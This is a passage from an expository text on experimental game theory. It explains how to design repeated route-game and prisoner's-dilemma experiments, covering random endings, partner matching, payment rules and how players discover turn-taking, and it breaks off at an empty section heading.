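In the route game, an unselfish player could make the prediction fail in a similar way. Someone who values each of the partner's points at more than a third of their own would give up the freeway even in a single round, because the partner's gain of 300 points would outweigh their own loss of 100. To detect such people, an experimenter can have a comparison group play single rounds with strangers, where giving up the freeway can't earn anything in return.

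Confused players can also appear kind. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, describes experiments with public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Many people pay in more when the others do, which researchers had taken as a sign that they care about reciprocity. But in 2016 Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that many people did the same when playing with computers that contributed at random. In a 2020 experiment, Andreozzi and his co-authors measured people's preferences again in every round, and by the tenth round about 60 per cent looked purely selfish. But learning does not explain everything, because when experimenters form new groups after cooperation has collapsed, people start contributing again, as if they had forgotten what they learned.

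Ken Binmore, the game theorist whose work Andreozzi discusses, says a fair test needs a simple, clearly presented task, adequate pay, and enough time for players to learn by trial and error. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, he wrote that more than half of all people fail to play the Nash equilibrium in their first prisoner's dilemma, but that about 90 per cent play it after about ten games. The pooled data are broadly consistent with his claim about experienced players. Where defection was the only equilibrium, 86 per cent defected at the start of the seventh match. But 66 per cent defected in the first match, so there were fewer early failures than Binmore described.

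The time subjects have to learn matters. In a 1978 experiment, Roth and Murnighan had people play a single match per treatment, and raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation by only 17 percentage points. Using the later data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same change would have increased cooperation by 61 points by the fifteenth match.

Critics object that these conditions can shield the theory from any unwelcome result, because its supporters can say that people who depart from equilibrium were confused, badly paid or inexperienced. Andreozzi likewise asks whether game theory would become unfalsifiable if its defenders could always say that players had misunderstood.

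In *Method in Experiment*, Smith (2002) argues that this problem affects every experiment, because each one tests a theory together with the assumptions needed to put it into practice. He uses pay as his example. If a prediction fails and someone blames the low stakes, the experimenter can repeat the study with higher ones. If the prediction fails again, the critic can keep asking for higher stakes. If it succeeds at ten times the original pay, the figure of ten comes from the experiment, not from the theory. Smith still wanted experimenters to answer such objections with new experiments, and to make the test harder whenever a theory passed. He also called it "something of a minor scandal" that economists blame low pay when their own models give the same prediction at any level of pay.

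Binmore's conditions are sensible, but until "adequate" and "enough" have numbers, a defender of the theory can dismiss a failed prediction by saying that the experiment didn't meet them. His own figure of about ten games is an example of such a number. Both sides could agree in advance on a quiz, a rate of pay and a number of practice matches, and then accept the result. A single disappointing result would still be open to dispute, but a long and varied series is much harder to explain away. Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, makes this point about the ultimatum game, where researchers have altered many conditions without finding any that reliably produce the predicted outcome. Guala (2005), in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, goes further and argues that some experiments have refuted the theory as people commonly understand it, because no change in the assumed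 preferences can account for all the results.

Sitzia and Sugden argue in *Implementing theoretical models in the laboratory* that an experiment which copies a model's assumptions tests general principles of choice, not what the model is supposed to explain about the world. A failed prediction in the route game would therefore count against self-interested equilibrium play without showing that a theory of traffic was wrong.

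For a strict test of that kind, the experimenter should set δ well below the threshold of 1/3. If δ is 1/4, two players can sustain turn-taking even if each values the other's points at only a tenth of their own, so a few offers would prove little. If δ is 0.1, they would have to value the other's points at about a quarter of their own. Players who value them at more than a third would also make offers in single rounds, so the comparison group would reveal such preferences. Only values between about a quarter and a third could then explain offers in the matches but none in the single rounds. If experienced players who had passed the quiz still made such offers often, supporters of the theory would have few other ways to explain the failed prediction.

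## Setting up the game: ending, matching, information and pay

The experimenter should settle on the experiment's purpose first, because it determines how the match should end, and the ending limits most of the later choices. A strict test of equilibrium in the route game needs a continuation probability well below 1/3, and players who believe that this is the probability. An experiment on how pairs discover turn-taking needs a long match.

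### Known, random and unannounced endings

In theory, players in an endless game discount the future, so a point in the next round is worth only δ points now, a point in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. Nobody can run an endless experiment, but in 1978 Roth and Murnighan introduced the substitute of ending the match at random. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, a point in the next round is worth δ points on average, so a player who cares only about average earnings faces the same trade-off as in the endless game. The chances that the first, second and third rounds take place are 1, δ and δ², and adding up the chances for all rounds gives the average length of a match, 1/(1 − δ) rounds. That is two rounds when δ is 1/2 and four when it is 3/4.

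A higher δ makes matches longer as well as making the future more important, so any extra cooperation might come from the length alone. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two by comparing random endings with fixed ones of equal expected length. In eight sessions, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round, and δ was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, players knew that a match would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Each session used all three lengths, with up to ten matches of each. The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated from the fourth match on, when most of the learning was over:

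| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0 | 9 | | | |
| Fixed, one round | 10 | | | |
| Random, two rounds on average | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Fixed, two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Fixed, four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

Round 1 gives the cleanest comparison, because at that point both groups can expect the same number of rounds. More people cooperated when the ending was random. In the last round of the four-round matches, cooperation fell to about the level of single-round games. The players probably did not overestimate how long a random match would last. When Dal Bó asked people in an additional experiment to estimate the length, 93 per cent gave the correct number or a lower one.

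Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant difference in cooperation between a known end, an unknown end and two random endings. A short experiment could easily miss the difference, because it may be small at first. In Dal Bó's first matches, 40 per cent of choices were cooperative with the four-round random ending and 32 per cent with the fixed one. By the fifth match, the last that every session reached, the figures were 47 and 25 per cent.

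A known last round is still a reasonable choice when everyone needs the same amount of time, as long as the experimenter expects cooperation to fall near the end. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in a meta-analysis by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), cooperation in the last round always dropped close to zero. How early the decline starts depends on the pace of the game. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2009) had students play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted exactly 60 seconds. Cooperation began to decline about halfway through when they divided the minute into eight rounds, but fell sharply only in the last five seconds when players could change their choice at any moment. A known end to 300 quick rounds would probably reduce cooperation mostly in the last few.

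The third option is to say nothing about when the match will end. Dal Bó objects that the experimenter then can't control what players believe, and that players don't know each other's beliefs. The phrase "at least 300 rounds", from the 2005 account of the route experiment, has this weakness. Turn-taking can be an equilibrium throughout if both players think that, from round 300 on, the chance of another round is always at least one in three, but the experimenters didn't ask them what they believed.

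A purely random ending with an average of 300 rounds would be precise but impractical. About one match in ten would be over by round 30, and one in twenty would last more than 900 rounds. To keep the length of the original experiment, it is better to guarantee 300 rounds and then roll a die after each round to determine whether the match continues, with a probability that everyone knows. The incentives change at round 300, which makes this a poor test of an exact threshold. But every pair has at least 300 rounds to discover turn-taking, and nobody knows in advance which round will be the last.

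### Separating patience from length

With an ordinary random ending, δ sets both how much players should care about the future and how long the experimenter can watch them. When δ is 3/4, only 13 per cent of matches last more than seven rounds. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, used this value of δ to compare four ways of dealing with the problem.

The first method was the ordinary random ending. The second guaranteed players four rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each round, after which payoffs stayed constant and the match ended at random. The third, which Fréchette and Yuksel devised, used blocks of four rounds. Players completed a block before learning whether the match had ended during it, and rounds after the end did not count. The fourth also began with four rounds of shrinking payoffs, but then replaced the rest of the match with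 a single choice, whose payoffs matched what "grim" and "always defect" would have earned from there on.

The 192 students played 12 matches in which joint cooperation was an equilibrium. They then played six in which a lower reward for cooperating meant that it no longer was. The last two columns give the percentage who cooperated in round 1:

| Method | Average rounds played per match | Joint cooperation an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
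|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending | 4.5 | 75 | 20 |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random ending | 7.5 | 53 | 25 |
| Blocks of four rounds | 6.1 | 61 | 18 |
| Shrinking payoffs, then one final choice | 5 | 68 | 18 |

Cooperation fell sharply under every method when it stopped being an equilibrium, but these averages don't show that experienced players hardly used the final choice in the last method to reward or punish what had happened before it. They treated the first four rounds as a short game with a known end. Under the other three methods, a player who had cooperated in round 1 was 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 5 if the partner had also cooperated in round 1. Under the last method, the difference was 3 points. Fréchette and Yuksel advise against using the last method to study endless games unless players can communicate.

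They recommend the ordinary random ending unless the research question calls for a different one. It produced the largest response to the change in payoffs, and its matches are short, so a session can include more of them. Its drawback is that chance has more influence on a session. Players were more likely to start a match by cooperating if their previous match had been long, and this effect was weaker with shrinking payoffs.

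Blocks are useful for studying turn-taking because they show more of each pair's sequence of choices. But in early matches, cooperation tended to recover a little whenever a new block began. In the route game, an experimenter could mistake such a recovery for a deliberate new offer. The effect had disappeared by the twelfth match, so blocks suit experiments with many matches. Blocks work badly when δ is low. If δ is 1/4, the fourth round of a block has only a 1 in 64 chance of counting, so players have little reason to think about it. A strict test with a low δ therefore needs many short matches with an ordinary random ending.

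Some players may not believe the announced continuation probability, since they know that the session has to end eventually. Dal Bó and Fréchette accept that a player's own estimate may differ from the announced one, and they trust comparisons between treatments more than exact values of δ. This is another reason to set δ far below the threshold of 1/3 in a strict test.

### Who plays whom

Partners have to stay together within a match so that each can reward or punish the other. The experimenter chooses whether to give them new partners for further matches. Playing more matches lets people learn what kind of game they are in. In the pooled data, this learning made them respond far more strongly to δ.

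New partners also create a larger game that nobody intended. If Ann defects against Ben, Ben may defect against Carol, and Carol may later meet Ann. The fear of such a chain could make Ann cooperate even when δ is too low to sustain cooperation within a single match. Experimenters use three main schemes, which differ in how far they prevent this. For 12 people they work out as follows:

| Scheme | Most matches possible | Can two people meet twice? | Can a player's choices affect how a later partner behaves? |
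|---|---|---|---|
| Random re-pairing | No limit | Yes | Yes |
| Round robin | 11 | No | Yes, through other players |
| Turnpike | 6 | No | No |

In a turnpike, the experimenter splits the room into two groups of six. Each person meets everyone in the other group once, in an order that prevents the effects of a choice from reaching anyone that person has yet to meet. Dal Bó used a scheme of this kind and needed up to 60 people in a session to get ten matches for each of the three lengths.

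A small laboratory may not need such caution. Friedman and Oprea randomly re-paired about ten people per session over at least 32 matches, so any two people met three or four times. Joint cooperation still averaged under 5 per cent in the sessions where each match had only one decision. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no difference in how players began a match under the three schemes. So people do not seem to use the larger game to sustain cooperation, although a critic could still raise the possibility in a strict test.

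Even with a turnpike, people tend to follow their previous partner's example, so habits spread through a session and make later matches statistically dependent on one another. Habits also carry over between treatments. In Dal Bó's experiment, when δ was 1/2, players cooperated in 38 per cent of their choices if they had come from matches with δ at 3/4, and in 15 per cent if they had come from single-round games. An experimenter who can afford it should use one treatment per session. Otherwise, half the sessions should run the treatments in reverse order, as in Dal Bó's experiment.

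This kind of learning is a problem in an experiment on discovery. Someone who has worked out how to take turns with one partner can teach it to the next, so only the first match shows how people discover turn-taking for themselves.

### What players know

An equilibrium prediction assumes that the players know the payoffs, so a test of equilibrium should show them the whole payoff table. Helbing and colleagues let the players discover three of the four payoffs for themselves, which is closer to the situation of a driver in an unfamiliar town. But if a pair fails to take turns, we can't tell whether the players had trouble learning the game or cooperating.

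Players also need to see what has happened. In the route game they can deduce the other's choice from their own payoff, but showing both choices is safer than relying on this. Helbing and colleagues also tried turning the screen background green whenever a pair had split between the roads. Two green rounds in a row with different payoffs meant that the players had just completed a cooperative episode. A signal like this makes it less likely that a pair fails because nobody noticed the episode. But players also learn from it that splitting is good, so it should be a separate treatment or left out.

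Help with coordination may have no effect if it is too abstract. Dal Bó displayed a random number at the front of the room every ten seconds and told players that they could use it to choose their actions. The players ignored it, although a pair could have used odd and even numbers to decide whose turn it was.

Players should not know who their partner is, because friends can compensate each other afterwards and strangers may worry about meeting later. A player who guesses has a 1 in 3 chance of being right with four people in the room, as in the route experiment, and a 1 in 11 chance with 12.

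Most economists avoid words such as "cooperate" and "defect" in the instructions, because they suggest how a decent person would behave. Dal Bó called one player's choices U and D and the other's L and R. "Freeway" and "side road" avoid the moral suggestion but may prompt driving habits, such as keeping to a familiar road. That is acceptable in a study of drivers, but A and B are better labels for a test of game theory. A hint about varying one's choices can also change how much players explore, so the experimenter should decide whether to include one.

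Dal Bó's players had an unpaid practice match before each treatment. This works well in an experiment on experienced play, but practice with a real partner would spoil an experiment on discovery, because a pair might find turn-taking before data collection begins. A quiz on the payoffs in all four cells and the chance of another round is safer, but it should not use turn-taking as an example.

Experimental economists also have a strong convention against deceiving participants. Their predictions depend on people believing the rules, and someone tricked in one study may distrust the die rolls in the next, even in a different laboratory. Leaving something out is usually acceptable if the instructions contain nothing false. An experimenter may therefore draw the random endings in advance, but must not pretend to draw them live. Experimenters can also use programmed partners without deception.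 In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), participants knew they were playing against robots that used the grim strategy.

### Which rounds to pay for

Pay has to depend on a player's own points. In the early random-ending experiments by Roth and Murnighan, the best player won a prize. As Dal Bó points out, this put the players in a contest where one person's gain was another's loss, so they had no reason to cooperate.

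The usual method is to pay for every round. In many other kinds of experiment, researchers pay for one randomly chosen decision instead, so that people treat each decision as if it were the only one. With a random ending, this changes the game. Round 1 takes place in every match, and in a match that ends immediately it is the only round that can be drawn. Early rounds are therefore more likely to earn money than the theory intends. These are the shares of a player's expected pay that depend on each round when δ is 3/4, if every round offers the same points:

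| Payment rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | All later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round, or only the last | 25% | 19% | 14% | 11% | 32% |
| One round drawn at random | 46% | 21% | 12% | 7% | 14% |

When δ is 3/4, the future should count three times as much as the present at the start of a match. If the experimenter pays for one randomly drawn round, it counts only 1.16 times as much, which is enough to reverse a prediction. In one treatment of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, which used this δ, a player who defected against a grim partner gained 18 points at once and lost 7 in every later round. Under normal payment, the expected loss is 21 points, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Under random-round payment, the loss would be equivalent to about 8 points, and two selfish players could not both cooperate in round 1 in equilibrium.

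Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, derived this bias towards the present, and their experiments with prisoner's dilemmas supported it. They also examined a third rule, paying only for the last round. The probability that a round is the last shrinks by the factor δ from one round to the next, just as the value of a point does in the endless game. So when players care only about their average earnings, paying for the last round creates the same incentives as paying for every round.

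The two rules create different incentives for people who dislike risk. If every round pays, someone who has already accumulated a good sum may care less about the next point, which does not happen if only the last round pays. Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, prove that last-round payment is the only rule that preserves the intended incentives whatever the players' attitude to risk. If there are several matches, they would draw one at random and pay for its last round. They also cite a survey of leading journals in which 56 per cent of experiments paid for every round and 37.5 per cent for one or more random rounds. Nearly half of the papers included no reason for the choice.

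In practice, it seems to matter little whether players are paid for all rounds or only the last. Dal Bó and Fréchette, who firmly reject paying for a random round, report that Sherstyuk and her co-authors found similar behaviour under both methods. For turn-taking, paying for every round is better. If only the last round paid, two players who had alternated perfectly would leave with very different amounts, depending on whose turn it was when the match stopped. And if the experimenter guaranteed 300 rounds, the first 299 choices would earn nothing directly.

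Pay should be high enough for players to notice how a single choice affects their earnings. In one of Dal Bó's games, a player who cooperated while the other defected gave up 12.5 cents, compared with one cent for an offer in the route experiment. His players earned about $19 on average for roughly an hour.

### A protocol for twelve seats

Suppose that a laboratory with 12 seats wants to find out how often strangers discover turn-taking in the route game.

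1. Form six pairs at random and start them together, with screens between the seats. Nobody can then easily identify a partner, and the session yields six independent observations.
2. Keep each pair together for one match and do not re-pair anyone. Later matches would mix discovery with what players had learned from earlier partners.
3. Guarantee 300 rounds, then roll a four-sided die for the whole room after each round and stop when it shows a four. This adds three rounds on average. Turn-taking remains an equilibrium, because the continuation probability of 3/4 is above 1/3. At ten seconds a round, the match takes about 50 minutes.
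4. Call the roads A and B, print the full payoff table, and show both players' choices after every round. A failure to take turns is then unlikely to come from ignorance of the payoffs.
5. Let people begin only after they have passed a quiz on the table and the die. Give no practice match and no hint.
6. Add 100 points to every payoff, so that a shared freeway pays 100 and turn-taking averages 200. The differences between the choices stay the same, but a player who always gives way while the other stays on the freeway ends with nothing instead of a debt.
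7. Pay four cents per 100 points for every round, plus five euros for attending. Over 300 rounds, a player on a shared freeway earns 12 euros and one who takes turns earns 24. The most that a session should cost is about 350 euros, apart from the few extra rounds.

A strict test of equilibrium can use the same laboratory, table, quiz and rate of pay, but it should set δ at 0.1 from the first round and have people play six turnpike matches. Six matches should be enough for most of the learning, since cooperation in Dal Bó's random-ending sessions with δ at 0 fell from 26 to 11 per cent within the first three. Behaviour can spread from one match to the next, so the whole session counts as one independent observation instead of six.

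## Giving players the time and the reason to explore

In the route game, one player has to risk 100 points on an offer before turn-taking can begin. The other player may not recognise the offer, because a trip on the side road looks the same whether the first player meant it as a proposal, made a mistake or was bored. Helbing and colleagues therefore argue that pairs need to explore, deliberately or by accident, before they can cooperate.

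Two willing players can also get in each other's way. This table shows how many points a player earns over two rounds with three of the four possible plans:

| | Other stays on the freeway | Other takes the freeway, then the side road | Other takes the side road, then the freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay on the freeway** | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| **Freeway, then side road** | −100 | −200 | 200 |
| **Side road, then freeway** | −100 | 200 | −200 |

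Two players who both want to alternate get 200 each if they start on different roads but lose 200 each if they start on the same one. If they keep switching at the same time, they continue to lose until one of them stays on the same road for a round. Stark and colleagues therefore treat coordination as a separate requirement, in addition to having the idea of alternating and being willing to give up the freeway.

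### How long chance takes

Helbing and colleagues estimate how long a pair will wait for a cooperative episode if neither player has a plan. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two players' switching rates. A player has to return to the freeway before leaving it again, so moves in the two directions are equally common. If the players act independently, both change roads between one round and the next with probability r₁r₂. They are then equally likely to move together to the side road, move together to the freeway, or swap roads in either of two ways. Half of these outcomes are swaps, so the probability of a cooperative episode is r₁r₂/2, and the average wait in rounds is

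T = 2/(r₁r₂).

The last two columns below follow from the same probability, if each change of round is a fresh draw:

| Switching rate of both players | Average wait | Chance of at least one episode in 30 rounds | In 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 rounds | 44% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 200 rounds | 14% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 800 rounds | 4% | 31% |

An experimenter who stops after 30 rounds may therefore report "no cooperation" among players who would have cooperated if they had had the opportunity. Even after 300 rounds, about seven in ten pairs with switching rates of 0.05 would not have had a single episode.

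Pairs also usually need more than one episode before turn-taking lasts. According to a curve that Helbing and colleagues fitted to the 17 successful pairs, half needed more than about seven episodes, and one in ten needed more than twenty. Seven episodes take about 350 rounds at switching rates of 0.2 and 1,400 rounds at rates of 0.1, which is almost four hours at ten seconds a round. A laboratory session can't easily run that long, so the experimenter has to consider how much players explore as well as how long they play. Because the two rates multiply, raising both by 41 per cent produces about as many episodes as doubling the length of the match.

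The multiplication also means that one inactive player can hold up an active one. If one player never changes roads, no match is long enough. But if one player changes in only 5 per cent of rounds and the other alternates in every round, the average wait is 40 rounds instead of 800.

Experimenters should report switching rates and the number of cooperative episodes for every failed pair. A pair that had no episodes may have needed more time, but a pair that had 15 episodes probably did not fail for lack of opportunity.

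### How far to trust the formula

Helbing and colleagues say that their two-person experiments confirm the formula well, but the test was lenient. For each successful pair, they compared the number of episodes before lasting cooperation with the number the formula predicts for that many rounds, using switching rates taken from those same rounds. The comparison shows that the two players' changes coincided about as often as they would by chance. This doesn't mean that anyone could have forecast when a pair would succeed, because the switching rates could be known only afterwards.

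Assuming that moves to the side road are as common as moves back does no harm, since the two counts can't differ by more than one in any sequence of choices. The assumption that the rates are steady matters more. Suppose both players change roads in 30 per cent of rounds during the first half of a match and in 10 per cent during the second. Their average rate of 20 per cent gives a wait of 50 rounds, but episodes would actually occur about every 40 rounds. If one player changes roads more often in the first half and the other in the second, episodes would occur about every 67 rounds.

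The assumption that players act independently matters most. If two players each visit the side road for one round in every ten, but never directly after the other, both have a switching rate of 0.2 and they never have a cooperative episode. A player who answers every offer in the next round produces episodes much faster than the formula predicts. Real players are likely to react to each other, for example by making fewer offers when nobody returns them.

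A harder test would use the switching rates from the first 50 rounds to forecast how many episodes each pair will have in the next 50. The experimenter could also pair people with a programmed partner that changes roads at random at a fixed rate, and tell them so. One of the two players would then be certain to switch at a steady rate, independently of the other, and the experimenter could check whether the wait depends on the rates as the formula implies.

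### A hint to vary one's choices

In some of the experiments, Helbing and colleagues told players that they could reach an average of 100 points per round "by variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint raised the average switching rate by 75 per cent compared with control experiments. If both players' rates rise by that much, an episode becomes about three times (1.75²) as likely in each round. A pair with initial switching rates of 0.1 would then wait 65 rounds for an episode on average, instead of 200. With initial rates of 0.05, the chance of at least one episode in 300 rounds would rise from 31 to 68 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide because the researchers do not describe the control group.

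It is debatable whether such a hint helps people discover turn-taking or gives them the answer. The hint doesn't mention alternating, or even the other player. Helbing and colleagues point out that players could have worked out from the instructions that taking turns was a good strategy, but that most did not seem to know this at first.

However, the other instructions already pointed towards turn-taking, so players who are also told to vary their choices have little left to work out. Because both players read the same hint, each also has more reason to expect the other to understand an offer to take turns. The success rate with the hint therefore does not show how often people discover turn-taking unaided.

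Counting the episodes could help to separate the two effects. If the hint only makes people change roads more often, pairs should have episodes sooner but still need about as many. If it also gives them the idea, they should need fewer.

An experimenter could also compare three sets of instructions. The first group gets no hint. Players in the second must visit the side road at least five times in the first 30 rounds, with no reason given. If they make five separate visits, they change roads in about a third of the rounds, and the average wait is 18 rounds. The third group reads a plain description of turn-taking. If the forced visits raise the success rate as much as the description does, the pairs without a hint had explored too little. If only the description helps, those pairs hadn't thought of taking turns. Pairs that fail even with the description probably have a player who doesn't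 want to take turns.

### Who leaves a shared freeway

Helbing and colleagues also looked for habits that distinguished successful pairs from failed ones. The most informative was how often players changed roads after scoring 0, which happens only when both players take the freeway. They measured this with a Z-coefficient, the share of a player's 0-scoring rounds after which the player switched to the side road. Pairs with a high enough average Z-coefficient tended to succeed.

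The S-coefficient was almost useless. It is the share of losses after which a player changed roads, minus the share of gains after which the player did so. Reinhard Selten and his co-authors had used a similar measure to distinguish drivers who leave a road after a bad day from those who stay because they expect everyone else to leave. In the route game, a player who alternates perfectly changes roads after every loss and every gain and so scores 0, which is also the average score for a player who chooses by tossing a coin.

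A higher Z-coefficient is not always better. If both players always leave a shared freeway, they meet on the side road and lose 200 points each. The chance that exactly one of them leaves is highest when each leaves half the time.

The result also does not prove that people with a high coefficient cause their pairs to succeed. Helbing and colleagues calculated the coefficient from all the rounds before lasting cooperation, which for a failed pair means the whole match. A player whose offers go unanswered may stop making them, so a low coefficient may be partly a result of the failure. Also, only seven pairs failed, and the researchers did not set a threshold in advance. A fairer test would be to measure the coefficient over the first 50 rounds and then predict which of a new set of pairs will succeed.

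### Learning by trial and error

People can sometimes learn to cooperate without understanding the game. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s in what they call the minimal social situation. Each of two people repeatedly presses one of two keys. One key rewards the other person and the second does not, but neither affects the presser's own payoff. In the strictest version, neither player knows that the other exists.

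A simple rule called "win-stay, lose-shift" would solve this problem quickly. Players repeat their last choice if they were rewarded and change it if they were not. If both withhold the reward in round 1, both change, and they reward each other from then on. If only one withholds it, the unrewarded player changes, so both withhold in round 2 and both reward in round 3. The pair therefore cooperates by round 3 at the latest.

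Real players are much slower. *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* reports that cooperative choices in earlier experiments typically reached about 75 per cent after 200 rounds. In the paper's own experiment, Colman, Pulford and colleagues had ten pairs play 200 rounds for 5 pence or nothing each time. None of the players guessed that they had a partner. Cooperation seemed to rise slowly, but the evidence is weak. A comparison of four blocks of 50 rounds just missed statistical significance, even though it treated the 20 players, rather than the ten pairs, as separate observations. An analysis of the round-by-round averages did find a significant increase.

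The researchers told five more pairs that their computers were linked and that others might affect their payments, and these pairs did slightly worse. Colman and colleagues suggest that this partial information gave players more false theories to test. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the result gives experimenters no reason to assume that extra information about a game always speeds up discovery.

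In the minimal social situation, players can explore without lowering their own payoffs in that round, because their choices don't affect them. In the route game, exploring lowers a player's payoff by 100 points. Win-stay, lose-shift does not produce turn-taking there, because taking turns requires a player to abandon a choice that has just earned the best payoff in the game. A player who has just won 300 points alone on the freeway stays there, while the other comes back from the side road, and both get 0. If they treat 0 as good enough, they stay on the freeway for good. If they treat it as a failure, both move to the side road, lose 200 points, move back together, and average −100 from then on.

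Helbing and colleagues' learning model avoids this by judging a response over a longer period. Each simulated player has a planned response to each of four situations, such as having just been alone on the freeway. When a situation recurs, the player compares its average payoff since the last occurrence with its average over the past two rounds. If the average since the last occurrence is lower, the player reverses its response to that situation.

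This is not enough. The simulated players start on the freeway and plan to stay there, so they would score 0 in every round, both averages would be 0, and they would never reverse anything. The researchers therefore added random reversals, which are more likely when recent payoffs are poor. The probability is 1 in 4 for a player averaging −200 points, 1 in 12 for one averaging 0, and zero for one averaging 100. A pair on a shared freeway keeps exploring, but stops once it is taking turns. If players kept exploring after reaching 100 points, cooperation could occasionally break down. According to the curve fitted to the simulations, half of the simulated pairs needed more than about five episodes, compared with about seven for people.

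The match is encouraging, but people may not learn this way. In Battle of the Sexes, a related game, two people want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is better. Hanaki (2005) notes in *Individual and Social Learning* that human players seem to recognise alternation easily in this game, but that researchers have struggled to reproduce it with standard learning models.

More exploration can also reduce cooperation. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) had pairs of learning algorithms play prisoner's dilemmas in which steady cooperation is best, and varied how often the algorithms chose at random. Greatly increasing exploration lowered cooperation in most of the conditions where the algorithms had cooperated at all, perhaps because algorithms that explore more learn more thoroughly that cooperating is risky. It raised cooperation only when the continuation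 probability and the reward for cooperating were both very high. In one such case, cooperation rose by about 31 percentage points, to slightly above the human level.

### Offering on purpose and teaching others

People who understand the payoffs do not need to discover turn-taking by accident. Sibly and colleagues told their players all four payoffs, and 9 of 16 pairs took turns in the 30-round version of the 29-and-1 game. Another 32 people played the same game in five matches of 14 rounds, with a new partner for each match. Although these matches had less than half as many rounds, 9 of 16 pairs took turns in the first match, 8 in each of the next two and 10 in each of the last two. Lack of time was therefore probably not the main reason that the other pairs failed to take turns.

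In all but one of the single-match pairs that failed by settling on the dominant choice, one player had tried early on to start taking turns by alternating. Sibly and colleagues conclude that the other player was resisting. Consistent with this, six of the 32 people in the five-match experiment never took turns with anyone. But some partners may not have understood what the alternating meant. When the researchers let pairs exchange messages in the single-match experiments, all 32 pairs in the two games with a dominant choice took turns. The messages may have made competitive people more cooperative, as Sibly and colleagues believe, or they may simply have explained the idea of taking turns.

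Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied whether people who have learned to take turns teach it to others. In their game, two fishermen each choose between a good spot and a bad one. If they choose different spots, each gets the full catch there, and if they choose the same one, they split it. The researchers set the catches so that the good spot was the dominant choice. At the University of Hong Kong, 192 students each played seven matches, always with a new partner and with a continuation probability of 9/10.

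In one version of the game, both players get 49 points if they share the good spot, and they get 98 and 42 if they split. In the other, they get 60 each if they share it, and 120 and 20 if they split. Taking turns averages 70 points in both, but an offer costs far more in the second version. The next table compares these costs with those in the other experiments:

| Game | Points lost on an unreturned offer | Average gain per round from taking turns | Rounds of turn-taking that make up for the loss |
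|---|---|---|---|
| Sibly and colleagues, 20 and 10 | 1 | 4 | ¼ |
| Cason and colleagues, 98 and 42 | 7 | 21 | ⅓ |
| Helbing and colleagues, 300 and −100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Sibly and colleagues, 29 and 1 | 10 | 4 | 2½ |
| Cason and colleagues, 120 and 20 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

Players often took turns in both versions of the fishing game, and did so more often in the version where making an offer meant giving up less. Among the pairs that succeeded, the most common pattern was for one player to choose the bad spot in round 1 and the other to choose it in round 2, which is the earliest a cooperative episode can happen. Two people choosing at random would wait eight rounds on average for such an episode, so these players were evidently making and answering offers on purpose.

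Players who had taken turns in an earlier match were more likely to do so again. When one of them met someone who had never done it, the experienced player was the more likely of the two to take the bad spot first and in every second round after that. Cason and colleagues regard this as teaching, because the teacher accepts a loss now to change what the other player does later. Teaching was more frequent when the loss was small. When both players had experience, though, the size of the loss did not affect how often they took turns.

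Generous people might also take the bad spot first, and do so more often when it costs less. Single-round matches, as in a strict test of equilibrium, would help tell them apart from teachers.

Other experiments have found people who teach in this sense. In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues found that some players try to influence what their opponents expect and lead the way to a better outcome, and that pairs seem to reach equilibrium more easily when one player is a teacher. Their evidence included players' predictions of what their opponents would do, since someone who doesn't choose the best reply to their own prediction is probably looking further ahead. In the route game, players don't need to be asked for predictions, because a selfish player never has a short-term reason to take the side road.

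The experienced players in the route experiment had less success as teachers. After playing in pairs, they formed groups of four for a larger version of the game. Stark and colleagues report that all seven groups whose members had all learned to take turns succeeded, and the other five failed, including three with two experienced members. Players in a group of four can't tell who did what, which makes teaching harder. Stark and colleagues infer that discovering turn-taking may be a bigger obstacle than becoming willing to cooperate. But the experimenters did not decide who gained experience. People who were unwilling to give up the freeway in a pair would have remained inexperienced, and they would also have been likely to make a group of four fail. Explaining turn-taking to a randomly chosen half of the players would separate the effect of knowledge from that of willingness.

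Pairs can also fail to alternate in a different way when giving way hurts a player less. *Learning to alternate*, by Arifovic and Ledyard, describes two common patterns in Battle of the Sexes. Pairs either settle quickly on one player's preferred outcome and stay there, or learn to alternate between the two players' preferred outcomes. The disadvantaged player in a settled pair has no better reply, because insisting on the other outcome would leave both with less. In the route game, a player who always gives way can gain 100 points in any round by returning to the freeway. One-sided arrangements are therefore less likely to last there, and pairs that fail to alternate usually end up sharing the freeway.

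### Making the first offers cheap

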